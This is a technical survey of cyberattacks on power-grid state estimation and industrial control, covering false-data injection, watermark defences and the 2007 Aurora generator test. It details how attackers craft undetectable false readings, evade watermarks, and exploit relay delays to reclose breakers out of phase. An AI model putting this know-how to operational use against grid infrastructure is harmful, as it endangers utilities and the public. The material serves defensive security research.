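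The true flows are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which correspond to angles of −0.1 at bus 2 and −0.2 at bus 3. If power is in units of 100 megawatts (MW), bus 3 draws 30 MW, 20 MW directly from bus 1 and 10 MW through bus 2. All three meters are equally accurate, and the example omits random errors to keep the numbers simple.

| Case | Readings (1–2, 1–3, 2–3) | Best-fitting flows | Residual | Angle at bus 3 |
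|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.2 |
| One faulty meter | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.0, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Coordinated readings | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 |

In the second case, the meter on line 2–3 has failed and reads 0.4. No pair of angles can produce these three flows, so the least-squares fit spreads the discrepancy over all the lines. If the meters' errors normally have a standard deviation of 0.02, the weighted sum of squares is 0.03/0.0004 = 75. Random errors alone would push this sum above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so the alarm goes off. But because there is only one more reading than the fit needs, the three residuals are equal in size, and the software can detect that a meter is wrong but can't identify which one.

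In the third case, an attacker raises the readings on lines 1–3 and 2–3 by 0.3 each. This is the error Hc for c = (0, −0.3). The readings fit perfectly, and the operators see a load of 90 MW at bus 3 instead of 30 MW, along with 30 MW of nonexistent generation at bus 2.

The angle differences around the loop from bus 1 to 2 to 3 and back must add up to zero. The faulty meter's readings fail because they give 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.3, while the coordinated readings pass because they give 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the DC model, with a flow reading on every line, the residual test checks only these loop sums. On a real grid, each flow has to be divided by its line's susceptance before adding. A false flow reading on a line that belongs to no loop, such as a single line out to a remote town, leaves no residual because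 there is no loop sum to check.

### How many meters an attacker needs

An attacker who controls only k of the m meters cannot change the other m − k readings, so the entries of Hc for those meters must be zero. This imposes m − k conditions on the n numbers in c. If there are fewer conditions than numbers, which means k is at least m − n + 1, some nonzero c always satisfies them, whichever meters the attacker controls. In the three-bus grid, any two meters are enough.

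The guarantee is only that some undetectable error exists, which may not be one the attacker wants. It also requires compromising many meters. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), assuming meters for the power entering at every bus and the flow on every line. On these grids, m − n + 1 is about three quarters of all the meters, but an attacker who could choose which meters to compromise needed only four.

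| Test grid | State variables (n) | Meters (m) | Always enough (m − n + 1) | Fewest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 8 | 27 | 20 | 4 |
| 14-bus | 13 | 54 | 42 | 4 |
| 30-bus | 29 | 112 | 84 | 4 |
| 118-bus | 117 | 490 | 374 | 4 |
| 300-bus | 299 | 1,122 | 824 | 4 |

The figure of four makes the attack seem easier than it is. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines, and 490 is 118 plus twice 186, so the simulation evidently counted a flow reading at both ends of every line. Changing the angle at one bus then alters both flow readings on each line connected to it, plus the reading at the bus itself and at each neighbouring bus. For a bus with a single line, that makes four. The attack that needs only four false readings is therefore almost certainly on a dead-end bus, where there is no loop to check, and it only moves some apparent load between that bus and its one neighbour.

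An attacker who wants to control more of the estimates must compromise more meters. On the 300-bus grid, the attacker had to compromise at most 27 meters to put a chosen error into any one angle if the other angles were free to change. If all the other estimates had to stay the same, the maximum rose to just under 40, with a median of about ten. To put errors into ten chosen angles, the attacker needed between 55 and 140 of the grid's 1,122 meters.

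Liu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who cannot choose which meters to compromise, for example because some substations have better locks than others. They picked meters at random and checked whether an attacker could use them to introduce any undetectable error. With 30% of the meters, this was possible in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid but only about 10% on the 118-bus grid. It was nearly always possible with more than 40% of the meters on the 300-bus grid and more than 60% on the 118-bus grid. Putting a chosen error into a chosen angle was harder, and succeeded in more than 60% of trials only when the attacker controlled more than 70% of the meters. Even the slowest of these random-meter searches took less than 20 seconds on an ordinary PC of the time.

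Two years later, a longer version of the paper under the same title (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) added an attack for cases where no false data fit exactly. Real readings usually leave some room below the alarm threshold, so false data that fit only approximately can still avoid an alarm. That room and the meters compromised limit how large an error the attacker can cause. In simulations where the attacker controlled at most a tenth of the meters, the errors were small for most state variables but much larger for a few on the 300-bus grid.

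### What the attacker has to know

All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows H. In 2009 Liu and colleagues thought that learning H would be difficult but possible, and mentioned a mapping system that contained every power plant, major substation and high-voltage line in North America. But a map doesn't show which lines are currently in service. In the 2011 version they put more weight on this problem, because maintenance and breakdowns often change the grid's configuration and normally only the control centre has the current one.

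Later work showed that attackers need less knowledge of the grid. In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010), Teixeira, Dán and colleagues proved that under certain conditions an attack computed for one configuration still works after changes elsewhere in the grid, provided the changes do not affect the line flows that the attack falsifies. An attacker may therefore need an up-to-date picture of only one region. Li and colleagues worked out the minimum an attacker must know to be able to create every undetectable error in the DC model. The attacker needs to know the loops in the grid and the relative properties of the lines in them, but not the absolute values of those properties or anything about lines outside the loops.

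In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) also tried to estimate the loop conditions from old readings alone. Using 186 snapshots of the flow on every line of the 118-bus grid, they produced an estimate that overlapped the true conditions by more than 99% when noise in the readings stayed below about 6%, and by about 91% at 10% noise. An attacker using this method would need to steal a complete archive of line flows instead of the grid model. Xiao and Weng consider such a theft plausible because outside analytics platforms increasingly process grid data, which could expose the data in transit or in storage.

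### Nonlinear estimation

Control centres usually estimate the grid's state with the full alternating-current (AC) equations, z = h(x) + e, in which the readings depend on products of voltages and on sines and cosines of angle differences. An undetectable attack is still possible in principle, because the false readings h(x + c) + e fit the false state x + c as well as the true readings fit the true state x. But the attacker can no longer compute the error once and use it at any time, as with Hc in the linear model, because the error is now h(x + c) − h(x), which depends on x. The attacker therefore also has to know the grid's state at the moment of the attack, at least in the affected area.

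*Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system*, a 2026 paper, counts it as an advantage for the operator that an attacker can hardly obtain the same estimate as the control centre. *Leveraging Convex Relaxation to Identify the Feasibility* (2025) describes further obstacles. Finding the best AC attack means solving a hard nonlinear optimisation problem, and the false data must balance power at every bus in the affected area. At a bus with no generator or load, for instance, the flows must add up to zero.

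Xiao and Weng argue that none of this fixes the test. The test measures how far the readings are from the nearest set that the grid's physics allows, and that distance is zero for any physically consistent readings, however the attacker found them. To show that an attacker could find such readings without the grid's model, they built the general form of the AC equations into a neural network, trained it on past readings, and used it to generate false data for simulated grids of 14 to 200 buses. However, Li and colleagues, whose group includes both Xiao and Weng, had to supply the grid's topology for their AC attack. They consider it an open problem to learn the loop structure of an AC grid from measurements alone. Both results come from simulations, and they are compatible because an attacker may find some undetectable errors without being able to find all of them.

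### A test on control-centre software

Teixeira and colleagues tested how real control-centre software would respond to an attack designed with the simple linear model. They set up a state-of-the-art package with a virtual grid of 14 substations, 27 buses and 40 lines. The package used nonlinear estimation and the largest-residual test. They designed the attack without accounting for voltage magnitudes, reactive power or the current state of the grid.

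They targeted the reading of power flow on a line between two substations. The line normally carries 260 MW but at the time carried about 15 MW in the reverse direction. To change this reading undetected, an intruder would also have to change six others, and the seven readings came from five substations. Since a single device usually collects and transmits all of a substation's readings, they reasoned that the intruder would have to break into five devices.

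The software accepted errors of up to 20 MW when only the target reading was falsified, but above 30 MW it detected the false reading and removed it. When all seven readings were falsified together, it raised no bad-data alarm at errors of 50, 100 or 150 MW. At an error of 150 MW, the software's estimate was 137.5 MW, close to the false reading of 135.2 MW. At 200 MW, the estimator failed to reach a solution.

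This is the best evidence that the linear theory applies to working software, and Teixeira and colleagues were surprised that such a crude attack got so far. However, they changed the numbers directly in the software's database, so they did not test whether an intruder could have reached the substations' equipment. Operators might also have noticed the attack even though it set off no bad-data alarm. Shifting the target by 100 MW meant raising another of the seven readings from 40 to 314 MW, which an experienced operator might well question. At a shift of 150 MW, the number of warnings from the contingency analysis rose from two to 27. Teixeira and colleagues feared that such warnings could lead operators to correct a problem that did not exist, but the warnings could also make someone suspicious.

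Some readings in this grid were much easier to falsify than others. To falsify any one of about a third of them, an attacker would have had to alter only three or four readings in total. For another third, the number was six to ten. The rest would have required altering more than 20 readings or could not have been falsified at all. Adding meters raised these numbers but did not make any vulnerable reading completely safe.

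The linear theory also allows errors of any size, but the flow on a real line has a maximum because it depends on the sine of an angle. A reading above that maximum is physically impossible. In some of their 2009 simulations, Liu and colleagues injected values 100 times larger than the true ones. In 2011 they used errors of twice the true value. The size of the error doesn't affect which meters the attacker needs in the linear model, so the meter counts remain valid, but the earlier simulations are weak evidence of what an operator would believe.

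### From a wrong estimate to a wrong dispatch

A false estimate can damage equipment only if a person or a system acts on it. The most direct way to cause this is to mislead the dispatch program. An attacker falsifies measurements so that load seems to have shifted from one bus to another and a heavily used line seems to have spare capacity. The program then sends more power through that line, and because the real loads have not changed, the real flow exceeds the line's limit. Earlier simulations had shown that this works with a simplified dispatch program.

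Chu and colleagues repeated the attack on a synthetic model of the Texas grid with 2,000 buses, simulating control-centre operations more realistically. Most modern grids follow the N-1 rule, which requires that losing any single line or generator does not overload anything else. Operators therefore keep a good deal of capacity in reserve. Even at the hour of peak demand, the most heavily loaded piece of equipment, a transformer, carried only 77% of its rated power. The attacker's simplified model predicted that false data would overload it. In the realistic simulation its flow did not change, because the transformer's limit had not affected the program's decision, so making the transformer look less loaded did not alter that decision. The result was the same for the five branches with the highest flows.

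Chu and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knew all of the control centre's procedures, even the cost of reserve power and the thresholds for including a line in the analysis. The worst attacks they found could overload a line only after another piece of equipment had gone out of service, so the attacker would have to cause that outage physically as well as control the measurements in a large part of the grid. They call this conceivable, but only for an extremely sophisticated attacker.

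The study used one synthetic grid, so its result may not hold for every operator. The result also depends on the grid meeting the N-1 rule at the time of the attack, and it covers only overloads. Other researchers have simulated attacks that raise operating costs or distort electricity prices without needing to damage equipment. But the study does undermine the inference that an undetectable attack would be catastrophic, which Liu and colleagues made in 2009 when they warned of blackouts across large areas. By 2011 they had become more cautious, and wrote that real-world constraints strictly limit such attacks, which "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids".

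The published evidence described here comes from mathematics, simulation and a laboratory test. Xiao and Weng cite Stuxnet and Triton as real examples of the threat, but neither involved a grid's state estimator. An attacker may also have little reason to attempt this. Falsifying readings at five substations requires access to equipment in all of them, and Teixeira and colleagues observe that someone with such resources could most likely do more harm to the grid in other ways.

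## Detecting falsified measurements

To pass the residual test, an attacker must control several meters at once and know how the grid's lines connect them. Stuxnet did not need this knowledge, but its replay of recorded readings worked only because nothing outside the infected controller checked whether the readings still responded to commands. Each of the main defences removes one of these advantages, so its value depends on what the attacker already has.

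### Protecting a chosen set of meters

A utility can make some readings much harder to falsify by encrypting and authenticating them and by guarding the equipment that sends them. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba et al., 2010) shows that, to detect these attacks in the linear model, a utility must protect a set of basic measurements, and that protecting such a set is enough. A set of basic measurements is a smallest possible set of readings from which the whole state can be calculated.

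This follows from the form of a hidden error, a = Hc, whose entries must be zero for every protected meter. If the protected readings determine all n state variables, only c = 0 satisfies this, so no hidden error is possible. Otherwise, the attacker can change any combination of angles that the protected readings leave undetermined without being noticed. In the three-bus grid of the previous section, protecting any two of the three line meters is enough. The 14-bus test grid needs 13 of its 54 meters protected and the 300-bus grid needs 299 of its 1,122, roughly a quarter in each case.

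Protection guarantees that false readings leave a residual, but the residual may still be too small to raise an alarm. Suppose the utility protects the meters on lines 1–2 and 1–3, and the attacker controls the one on line 2–3. With the same meter accuracy and alarm threshold as before, the attacker can add up to about 7 MW to that reading without raising an alarm. The operators will then see the same amount of false load at bus 3, far less than the 60 MW in the coordinated attack.

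Jolfaei and Kant, in *On the Silent Perturbation of State Estimation in Smart Grid*, describe an attacker who exploits this margin with only an approximate model of the grid. The attacker shifts the estimate over successive rounds, in steps small enough that each has a chance of passing. The software may reject some steps as bad data, but the attacker can keep trying. As a countermeasure, they propose comparing the energy of the residuals with its expected value using a paired t-test, a statistical test that can detect a small but consistent difference. They simulated both the attack and the countermeasure on the 14-bus grid with load patterns from New York.

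Jolfaei and Kant also consider it unrealistic to assume that any meter is completely safe from all attackers, however powerful. Malware in the control centre could change readings after they arrive. Encryption also doesn't prevent tampering with the physical quantity being measured. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues give the example of someone heating the air around a temperature sensor, which then sends a false but correctly authenticated reading.

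### Ranking meters by how hard they are to falsify

A utility that cannot protect a quarter of its meters at once must choose which to protect first. Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson proposed the security index in 2010 to guide this choice. A meter's index is the smallest number of readings, including its own, that an attacker must alter to falsify that meter's reading without adding to the residual. Formally, the index of meter k is the smallest possible number of nonzero entries in a = Hc, given that the entry for meter k equals 1.

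Calculating the index exactly is slow. In the lecture slides *Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimators in Electric Power Systems*, Sandberg, Dán and colleagues (2011) report 6,700 seconds for the 300-bus grid and about 5.7 days for a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 buses. They found a faster method for grids with a meter at both ends of every line and one at every bus. On such a grid, an attacker can always keep the number of falsified readings to a minimum by dividing the buses into two groups and shifting every angle in one group by the same amount. The attacker must then falsify two readings on each line between the groups and one at each bus where such a line ends.

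Isolating a bus connected by one line requires falsifying four readings, as Liu and colleagues found, and isolating a bus connected by two lines requires falsifying seven. Finding the division that cuts the fewest lines is a standard problem with fast algorithms. Sandberg and colleagues used it as an approximation, ignoring the bus readings during the search. This took 0.044 seconds on the 300-bus grid and 30 seconds on the Polish grid, and it gave the exact answer for every meter on the 14-bus grid.

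The utility can then look for the easiest remaining attacks, protect the meters that raise the lowest index the most, and repeat. On the 14-bus grid, this worked better than protecting meters at random and ruled out every hidden attack once 13 meters were protected, the minimum possible under the theorem. But an attacker who knows the grid can run the same calculation to find the easiest target.

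Counting meters can also be misleading, because readings often pass through other substations on their way to the control centre. One break-in may expose many readings. Sandberg and colleagues therefore also counted how many substations an attacker would need to break into, and proposed rerouting the data so that physically related readings do not all pass through the same substation.

### A secret signal in the commands

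Replay attacks call for a different defence because recorded readings are genuine, so they are consistent with one another. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, a summary of a talk at a University of California research centre, compares the attackers to burglars who play old footage to a security camera. In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defence for plants under continuous automatic control, in which the controller adds a small random signal, the watermark, to its commands. Recorded readings reflect an old watermark instead of the current one, which distinguishes them from live readings.

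The method uses a linear model of the plant:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ

Here x is the plant's state, u the commands, y the readings, and w and v random noise. At each step k the controller predicts the next readings and compares them with those that arrive. Let r be the difference and M its normal covariance matrix, which describes how large the differences usually are and how they vary together. The detector adds up the scaled squares of the last T differences,

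g = Σ rᵢᵀM⁻¹rᵢ

and raises an alarm when g passes a threshold. With m sensors and no attack, g averages mT.

Without a watermark, this test usually fails to detect a replay. The controller bases its predictions on the readings it receives, so it soon predicts the recorded values as well as it predicted the originals. Each step multiplies the initial mismatch by a matrix F, which depends on the plant and the controller. In many systems the mismatch shrinks toward zero, but in others it grows, and the ordinary detector catches the replay without a watermark.

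With a watermark of covariance Q, the controller's predictions include the effect of the new signal but the recording contains the effect of the old one. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of these methods, give the resulting average of g during a replay:

mT + 2T·tr(CᵀM⁻¹CU), where U = BQBᵀ + FUFᵀ

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and U measures how much of the watermark's effect accumulates in the state. The watermark also disturbs the plant. Engineers measure control performance by a penalty that combines squared deviations from the target with squared commands, and the watermark raises this penalty by tr[(V + BᵀSB)Q], where V is the weight on the commands and S comes from calculating the best controller. Both this increase and the rise in g are proportional to the watermark's strength, so the operator cannot strengthen the watermark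 to raise g further without also worsening control.

A plant with one sensor and one actuator illustrates the size of these effects. Let A, B and C, both noise variances and both cost weights equal 1. A watermark with a variance of 0.25 raises the control cost by 29% and the average of g per reading from 1 to about 1.2 during a replay. If the operator sets the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, a replay triggers an alarm in only about 12% of ten-reading windows. Over a thousand readings, which take 17 minutes at one reading per second, g averages 1,195 against a threshold of 1,075, and the detector nearly always catches the replay. Short windows would also make a 5% false-alarm rate intolerable, since ten-second windows would produce about 430 false alarms a day.

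Weerakkody and colleagues simulated a system of four water tanks and accepted a 30% increase in control cost in their main demonstration. They also describe a more specific detector, which simulates the plant's response to the watermark and checks whether the real readings correlate with it. The comparison can help distinguish an attack from a broken component.

### Attackers who learn the signal or the plant

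The watermark depends on secrecy. An attacker who reads the commands and has a model of the plant can simulate the correct response and send that instead of a recording. *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) showed that an attacker can learn the model by eavesdropping on commands and readings. The attacker uses an adaptive filter to learn how the commands affect the readings, separates out the watermark, and adds its expected effect to the false readings. In 500 simulations of a simplified chemical plant, the detector raised an alarm during a median of more than 90% of the attack time when the attacker only replayed readings, and about 20% when the attacker learned the model.

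Rubio-Hernán and colleagues responded by switching the watermark between three random processes with different averages and spreads. This improved detection, and switching every seven steps helped more than switching every 20. An attacker who learns faster would presumably force the operator to switch more often.

Watermarks are also vulnerable because computers usually produce "random" signals from a formula. Weerakkody and colleagues describe how an insider could use past readings to recover the watermark, then the numbers that generated it, and finally the formula's secret constants. The insider could then predict every later watermark. Weerakkody's team recommends a cryptographically secure generator and encrypted commands.

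An attacker who can add commands and knows the plant's model can defeat even a perfectly secret watermark without replacing the live readings. The attacker calculates the effect of the added commands and subtracts it from the readings, which leaves the correct response to the watermark intact.

*Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) proves a stronger guarantee, but only for systems whose actuators, the devices that carry out commands, are uncompromised. Under certain conditions, even an attacker who controls every sensor can remain undetected only if the distortion added to the readings has a mean square of zero. At Natanz, Stuxnet controlled the valves as well as the readings. Its code also ran inside the controller, where it could have read any watermark before the valves received it. A simpler check outside the controller might have detected the attack, because Stuxnet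 replayed recorded readings that repeated every 21 seconds, and real sensor noise does not repeat.

Other designs avoid degrading control by watermarking the readings. In Liu, Mo and Johansson's version, each sensor passes its signal through a secret filter, and the controller applies the inverse filter to recover it exactly. When the filter settings change, the controller decodes old recordings wrongly. The design moves the secret into the sensors, and if someone tampers with the measured quantity itself, the sensor still filters the false reading correctly.

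### Changing the system the attacker has modelled

An attacker on a power grid needs H to calculate Hc, so operators could try to make the attacker's copy of H out of date, which is called a moving-target defence. Some transmission lines have equipment that can alter their susceptance, which changes H.

In the coordinated attack on the three-bus grid, the attacker adds 0.3 to the readings on lines 1–3 and 2–3, assuming that every susceptance is still 1. The table gives the weighted sum of squared residuals after different secret changes to the susceptances. A sum above 3.84 triggers an alarm.

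| Secret change in susceptance | Mismatch around the loop | Sum of squares | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No |
| Line 1–3, up 10% | 0.027 | 0.7 | No |
| Line 1–3, up 50% | 0.1 | 10.2 | Yes |
| Line 1–2, up 50% | 0 | 0 | No |
| Lines 1–3 and 2–3, both up 50% | 0 | 0 | No |

The change must therefore be large enough and in the right place. Raising line 1–2 has no effect because the attack does not falsify that line, and raising the other two equally preserves the ratio on which the attack depends. No change can expose an attack on a line that belongs to no loop. On the standard test grids, the attack that needs the fewest falsified readings, four around a dead-end bus, would therefore go undetected by any such defence. Changing a line also redirects real power, so operators cannot choose the changes for security alone.

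The attacker's next step is to learn the new properties. Xiao and Weng needed 186 snapshots of line flows to estimate the loop conditions of the 118-bus grid. Jolfaei and Kant write that state estimation runs every few minutes, and at that pace 186 snapshots take less than a day. The operators would need to change the lines' properties more often than that, or keep the flow readings secret.

Weerakkody and colleagues propose applying the same idea to controlled plants by attaching extra devices instead of changing what is already there. The devices, such as circuits with variable resistors, respond to the plant's state in a way that changes constantly, following a pattern that only the operator knows. An attacker who disturbs the plant also disturbs the devices, but cannot calculate how to hide the effect on their readings. In a simulation with the four tanks, an attacker who knew the pattern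 could add 5 volts to the pump commands without being detected, while one who did not was detected after adding only 0.2 or 0.3 volts. The simulated devices changed at every step, and the researchers left open how well an attacker could learn a pattern that changes more slowly.

Obata, Kobayashi and Yamashita (2022), in *Sensor Scheduling-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks*, choose at random which sensors feed each estimate. In the linear model, this can help against an attacker who prepares false data for one selection. It cannot by itself expose an error of the form Hc across all the sensors, because the error keeps that form in any selection of them.

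### Detectors trained on past readings

Whereas the residual test checks whether readings are physically possible, a learned detector checks whether they are likely given past data. Balahewa, Bjorndal and colleagues, who study attacks on small local grids, explain that these methods usually train a model offline on historical or real-time data to learn statistical or temporal patterns. In the three-bus example, such a detector could flag a load of 90 MW at bus 3 if the load there had never exceeded 40 MW, even though the readings are physically consistent.

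This stops an attacker who makes large or badly timed changes. An attacker who adapts can search the hidden errors for one that also produces a normal-looking load for the time of day. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test candidates in private, and one who has stolen enough past readings could train a substitute. Xiao and Weng have already trained a neural network on past readings to generate consistent false data. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of simulated attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would perform once attackers design their data to avoid it.

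The detector should still reduce the harm an attacker can do, because errors that look normal tend to be smaller. But if operators retrain it on readings an attacker has already altered, it could start classifying gradual changes as normal. The same problem affects watermarking when the operator must learn a model from data. Liu, Mo and Johansson describe an algorithm for learning the model and assume no attack takes place during learning.

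The University of Georgia's *Researchers protecting solar technologies from cyberattack* describes a deep-learning detector for solar power converters that needs only one voltage sensor and one current sensor. Using so few sensors makes it cheap to install, but an attacker who controls both can falsify all of the detector's input.

### Sensors outside the compromised network

Independent sensors can expose false readings that pass every consistency check. Bobba and colleagues considered both these sensors and protected meters. If the operator can independently verify a suitable voltage angle, one fewer meter needs protection. In the three-bus attack, an independent measurement at bus 3 would give an angle of −0.2, while the estimate is −0.5. A measurement at bus 2 would not expose the attack, because the attack leaves that angle unchanged.

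Phasor measurement units can measure voltage angles directly, using satellite time signals to compare waves at distant places. They typically report 30 or 60 times a second. But a different kind of instrument does not necessarily provide an independent measurement. The attacker that Jolfaei and Kant describe can alter phasor readings in transit as well as ordinary ones, so the utility would need to send some phasor readings by a route the attacker cannot reach. At Natanz, the pressure controllers were connected directly to the sensors, but Stuxnet may still have reached the controllers over a data link.

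Checking measurements against an extra sensor requires no secret signal and no model that the attacker could steal. Someone must still compare the two sources and decide which to believe, and the extra sensor can break. An attacker who knows about the sensor can attack it separately, tamper with the quantity it measures, or choose an error that leaves its reading unchanged.

### Evidence from simulations and laboratories

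Most of the results above are proofs or simulations. The simulated plants in the watermarking studies obey the same kind of linear equations that the detector uses, so the detector does not have to distinguish an attack from errors in its own model. Real plants are not exactly linear, and Weerakkody and colleagues warn that a watermark must never be large enough to push a plant outside its normal operating range. Liu, Mo and Johansson left tests under real conditions to future work.

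Watermarking has the most laboratory evidence. Weerakkody and colleagues mention experiments with vehicles and on an industrial-control testbed. *Cyber-Secure and Safe Operation of Solar Photovoltaic Power Distribution Systems*, from Texas A&M, describes testing it against several attacks, both on a grid-connected 3-kilowatt solar inverter and on physical equipment linked to a simulation. *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, an article in the trade magazine POWER, also describes tests against attacks on the automatic control that balances generation with demand.

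These systems adjust their outputs continuously, so a watermark can be added to the adjustments. But the shutdown valve of a safety instrumented system may not move for a year, and moving it at random could shut down the plant. The nearest equivalent for such a valve is the periodic proof test.

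## The 2007 Aurora test and the relays that guard generators

An attacker who can operate a circuit breaker may be able to destroy a generator without falsifying any readings. In the Aurora test of March 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government site, wrecked a diesel generator by repeatedly disconnecting it from the grid and reconnecting it a moment later, out of step. Protective relays control the breakers used in such an attack. Engineers give relays a short delay to prevent needless trips, and the attack happens within that delay.

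### Synchronism and the relay that checks it

In North America, generator and grid voltages both alternate at 60 cycles a second. Before an operator closes the breaker that connects the two, their voltages must match in size, frequency and phase. A generator that is 180° out of phase reaches its peak as the grid reaches its trough. After the breaker closes, the generator stays in step by itself, because if it gets slightly ahead of the grid it delivers more power, which slows it down.

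A synchronism-check relay measures the voltages on the two sides of an open breaker and blocks any command to close it until they match within a tolerance. The usual tolerance is 10 to 20°, and closing within it puts only a small torque on the generator, according to *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011) from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute. A modern relay can block closing within three cycles, or a twentieth of a second, according to *Myth or Reality* (2010) by Zeller of Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, a large relay manufacturer.

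The check covers only its own breaker. Suppose an intruder opens a breaker in a substation several miles from the power station and leaves the generator's breaker closed. The voltages on both sides of the generator's breaker remain identical because both sides are now cut off from the grid, so the check at the generator detects nothing. Only a check at the substation could stop the intruder from reclosing the breaker there.

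EPRI calculates that the distant breaker can cause as much torque as the generator's own breaker, because the same transformers and lines limit the current in both cases. It considers unattended substations easier to get into than power stations. But if several lines connect the power station to the grid, the intruder must open a breaker on each and, for the greatest effect, close them all at the same moment.

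### A fifth of a second without load

When the breaker opens, the generator stops delivering power but the engine or turbine keeps driving it. The governor, which cuts the fuel or steam, takes a second or more to respond. Until then, all the driving power goes into speeding up the rotor.

The inertia constant H describes how much the rotor resists this. It is the energy stored in the rotor at normal speed divided by the machine's rated power, so a rotor with H = 2 s stores as much energy as the machine delivers in two seconds at full output. Stored energy grows with the square of speed, so speeding the rotor up by 1% takes about 2% more energy. This leads to the swing equation:

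df/dt = (Pₘ − Pₑ)/S × f₀/(2H)

Pₘ is the mechanical power going in, Pₑ the electrical power going out, S the rated power and f₀ the normal frequency. When a generator loses its full load, (Pₘ − Pₑ)/S is 1. With H = 2 s, its frequency rises by 60/(2 × 2) = 15 hertz (Hz) per second, and after t seconds it has gained ½ × 15 × t² cycles on the grid. At 0.2 s it runs at 63 Hz and has gained 0.3 of a cycle, or 108°. The true angle is a little larger, because a loaded generator is already slightly ahead of the grid when the breaker opens.

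If the breaker closes at that moment, the mismatch between the two voltages drives a large current through the generator's windings. The current produces a torque that pulls the rotor back towards the grid's angle. A heavy rotor cannot jump there, so the shaft and the coupling to the engine twist. For an idealised machine without electrical resistance, the peak torque is

T = E²/(x + xₛ) × [sin δ + 2 sin(δ/2)]

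Here δ is the angle at closing and E is the voltage. The reactance x measures how strongly the generator's windings oppose a sudden current, and xₛ measures the same for the rest of the circuit, up to the grid. The sin δ term also governs normal power flow. The other term appears because current in a winding cannot change instantly, which adds a temporary offset. The sum in brackets is greatest at 120°, which EPRI also gives as the worst case.

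The table compares how soon the 15 Hz/s machine and a milder example from EPRI reach various angles. The EPRI generator has H = 5 s and speeds up at 3 Hz/s when it loses a load of half its rated power.

| Angle at closing | Time at 15 Hz/s | Time at 3 Hz/s | Peak torque as share of worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.06 s | 0.14 s | 13% |
| 40° | 0.12 s | 0.27 s | 51% |
| 108° | 0.20 s | 0.45 s | 99% |
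| 120° | 0.21 s | 0.47 s | 100% |
| 180° | 0.26 s | 0.58 s | 77% |

Whether the worst case breaks anything depends on the grid as well as the machine. Manufacturers design generators to survive a short circuit at their terminals, which produces a peak torque of E²/x. Reclosing at 120° exceeds that torque whenever xₛ is less than about 1.6 times x. For a generator with x = 0.2, in relative units where a torque of 1 is the rated torque, a short circuit produces a torque of 5. Reclosing at 120° produces 8.7 if the grid is strong and close (xₛ = 0.1), but only 4.3 if a long line separates the generator from the grid (xₛ = 0.4).

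According to an American standard quoted by EPRI, the most severe cases, in which a breaker connects a generator to a strong grid 120° or 180° out of phase, may require rewinding the generator or extensively repairing its rotor. Smaller shocks cause metal fatigue that accumulates, so an attacker may be able to break the shaft by repeating a shock that did not break it the first time.

### Relays that wait on purpose

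A generator has many other protective functions, but Zeller's survey of 14 of them finds few that could act in time. Overcurrent relays detect no excess current until the breaker has closed again. The function that detects a generator running as a motor waits 20 seconds to act, and the one that detects a generator slipping out of step waits three seconds.

Rising frequency is an earlier sign, but it also occurs when a large customer disconnects, which does not justify shutting down a power station. Relays therefore average several samples before they act, and engineers usually add a delay. Zeller estimates that the averaging and delay together leave an attacker about 15 cycles, or a quarter of a second. *Aurora Vulnerability* (Bernabeu and Katiraei, 2011) describes opening and reclosing a breaker in as little as 10 to 15 cycles. By then, the 15 Hz/s machine would be 75° to 169° out of phase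 with the grid.

EPRI considers a relay that trips the generator at 61.2 Hz. If the generator's frequency rises at 3 Hz/s, it reaches this limit after 0.4 s, when it is already 86° ahead of the grid. The machine whose frequency rises at 15 Hz/s passes the limit after only 0.08 s, when it is 17° ahead, but the relay still has to confirm the reading and the breaker needs time to open. Engineers can't lower the limit much, because a North American reliability standard requires settings that keep generators connected through moderate disturbances. Losing power stations makes a disturbance worse.

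A proof test would find no fault in any of these relays because they work within their specifications. A failure rate calculated from broken relays would not include this kind of attack.

The attack does not work everywhere. If the separated area uses exactly as much power as its generator produces, the generator doesn't speed up. The two sides may still drift out of phase slowly, but an intruder would find it hard to predict when the angle between them becomes damaging. A backup generator that runs only when disconnected from the grid is at little risk. Zeller considers generators with a single line to the grid the most likely targets, since opening one breaker cuts them off.

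### The Idaho test

The control-system consultant Joe Weiss writes in the Control Global article *18 years later* that the laboratory had already damaged a small motor in 2006 by reconnecting it out of phase. The full-scale test was a project of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Peterson (2014), a security specialist, went through the department's internal papers and found a cost estimate of $2.8 million and a weekly report that the test had ended successfully on 4 March 2007. The test was then code-named Pandora.

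The diesel generator weighed 27 tons, but accounts differ on its electrical size. GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015), a technical note from another relay manufacturer, gives 3.8 megavolt-amperes (MVA), while Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack* gives 2.25 MW. Megavolt-amperes also count current that delivers no net power, but that would account for only part of the gap. The rest could be explained if the engine could not drive the generator at its full rating.

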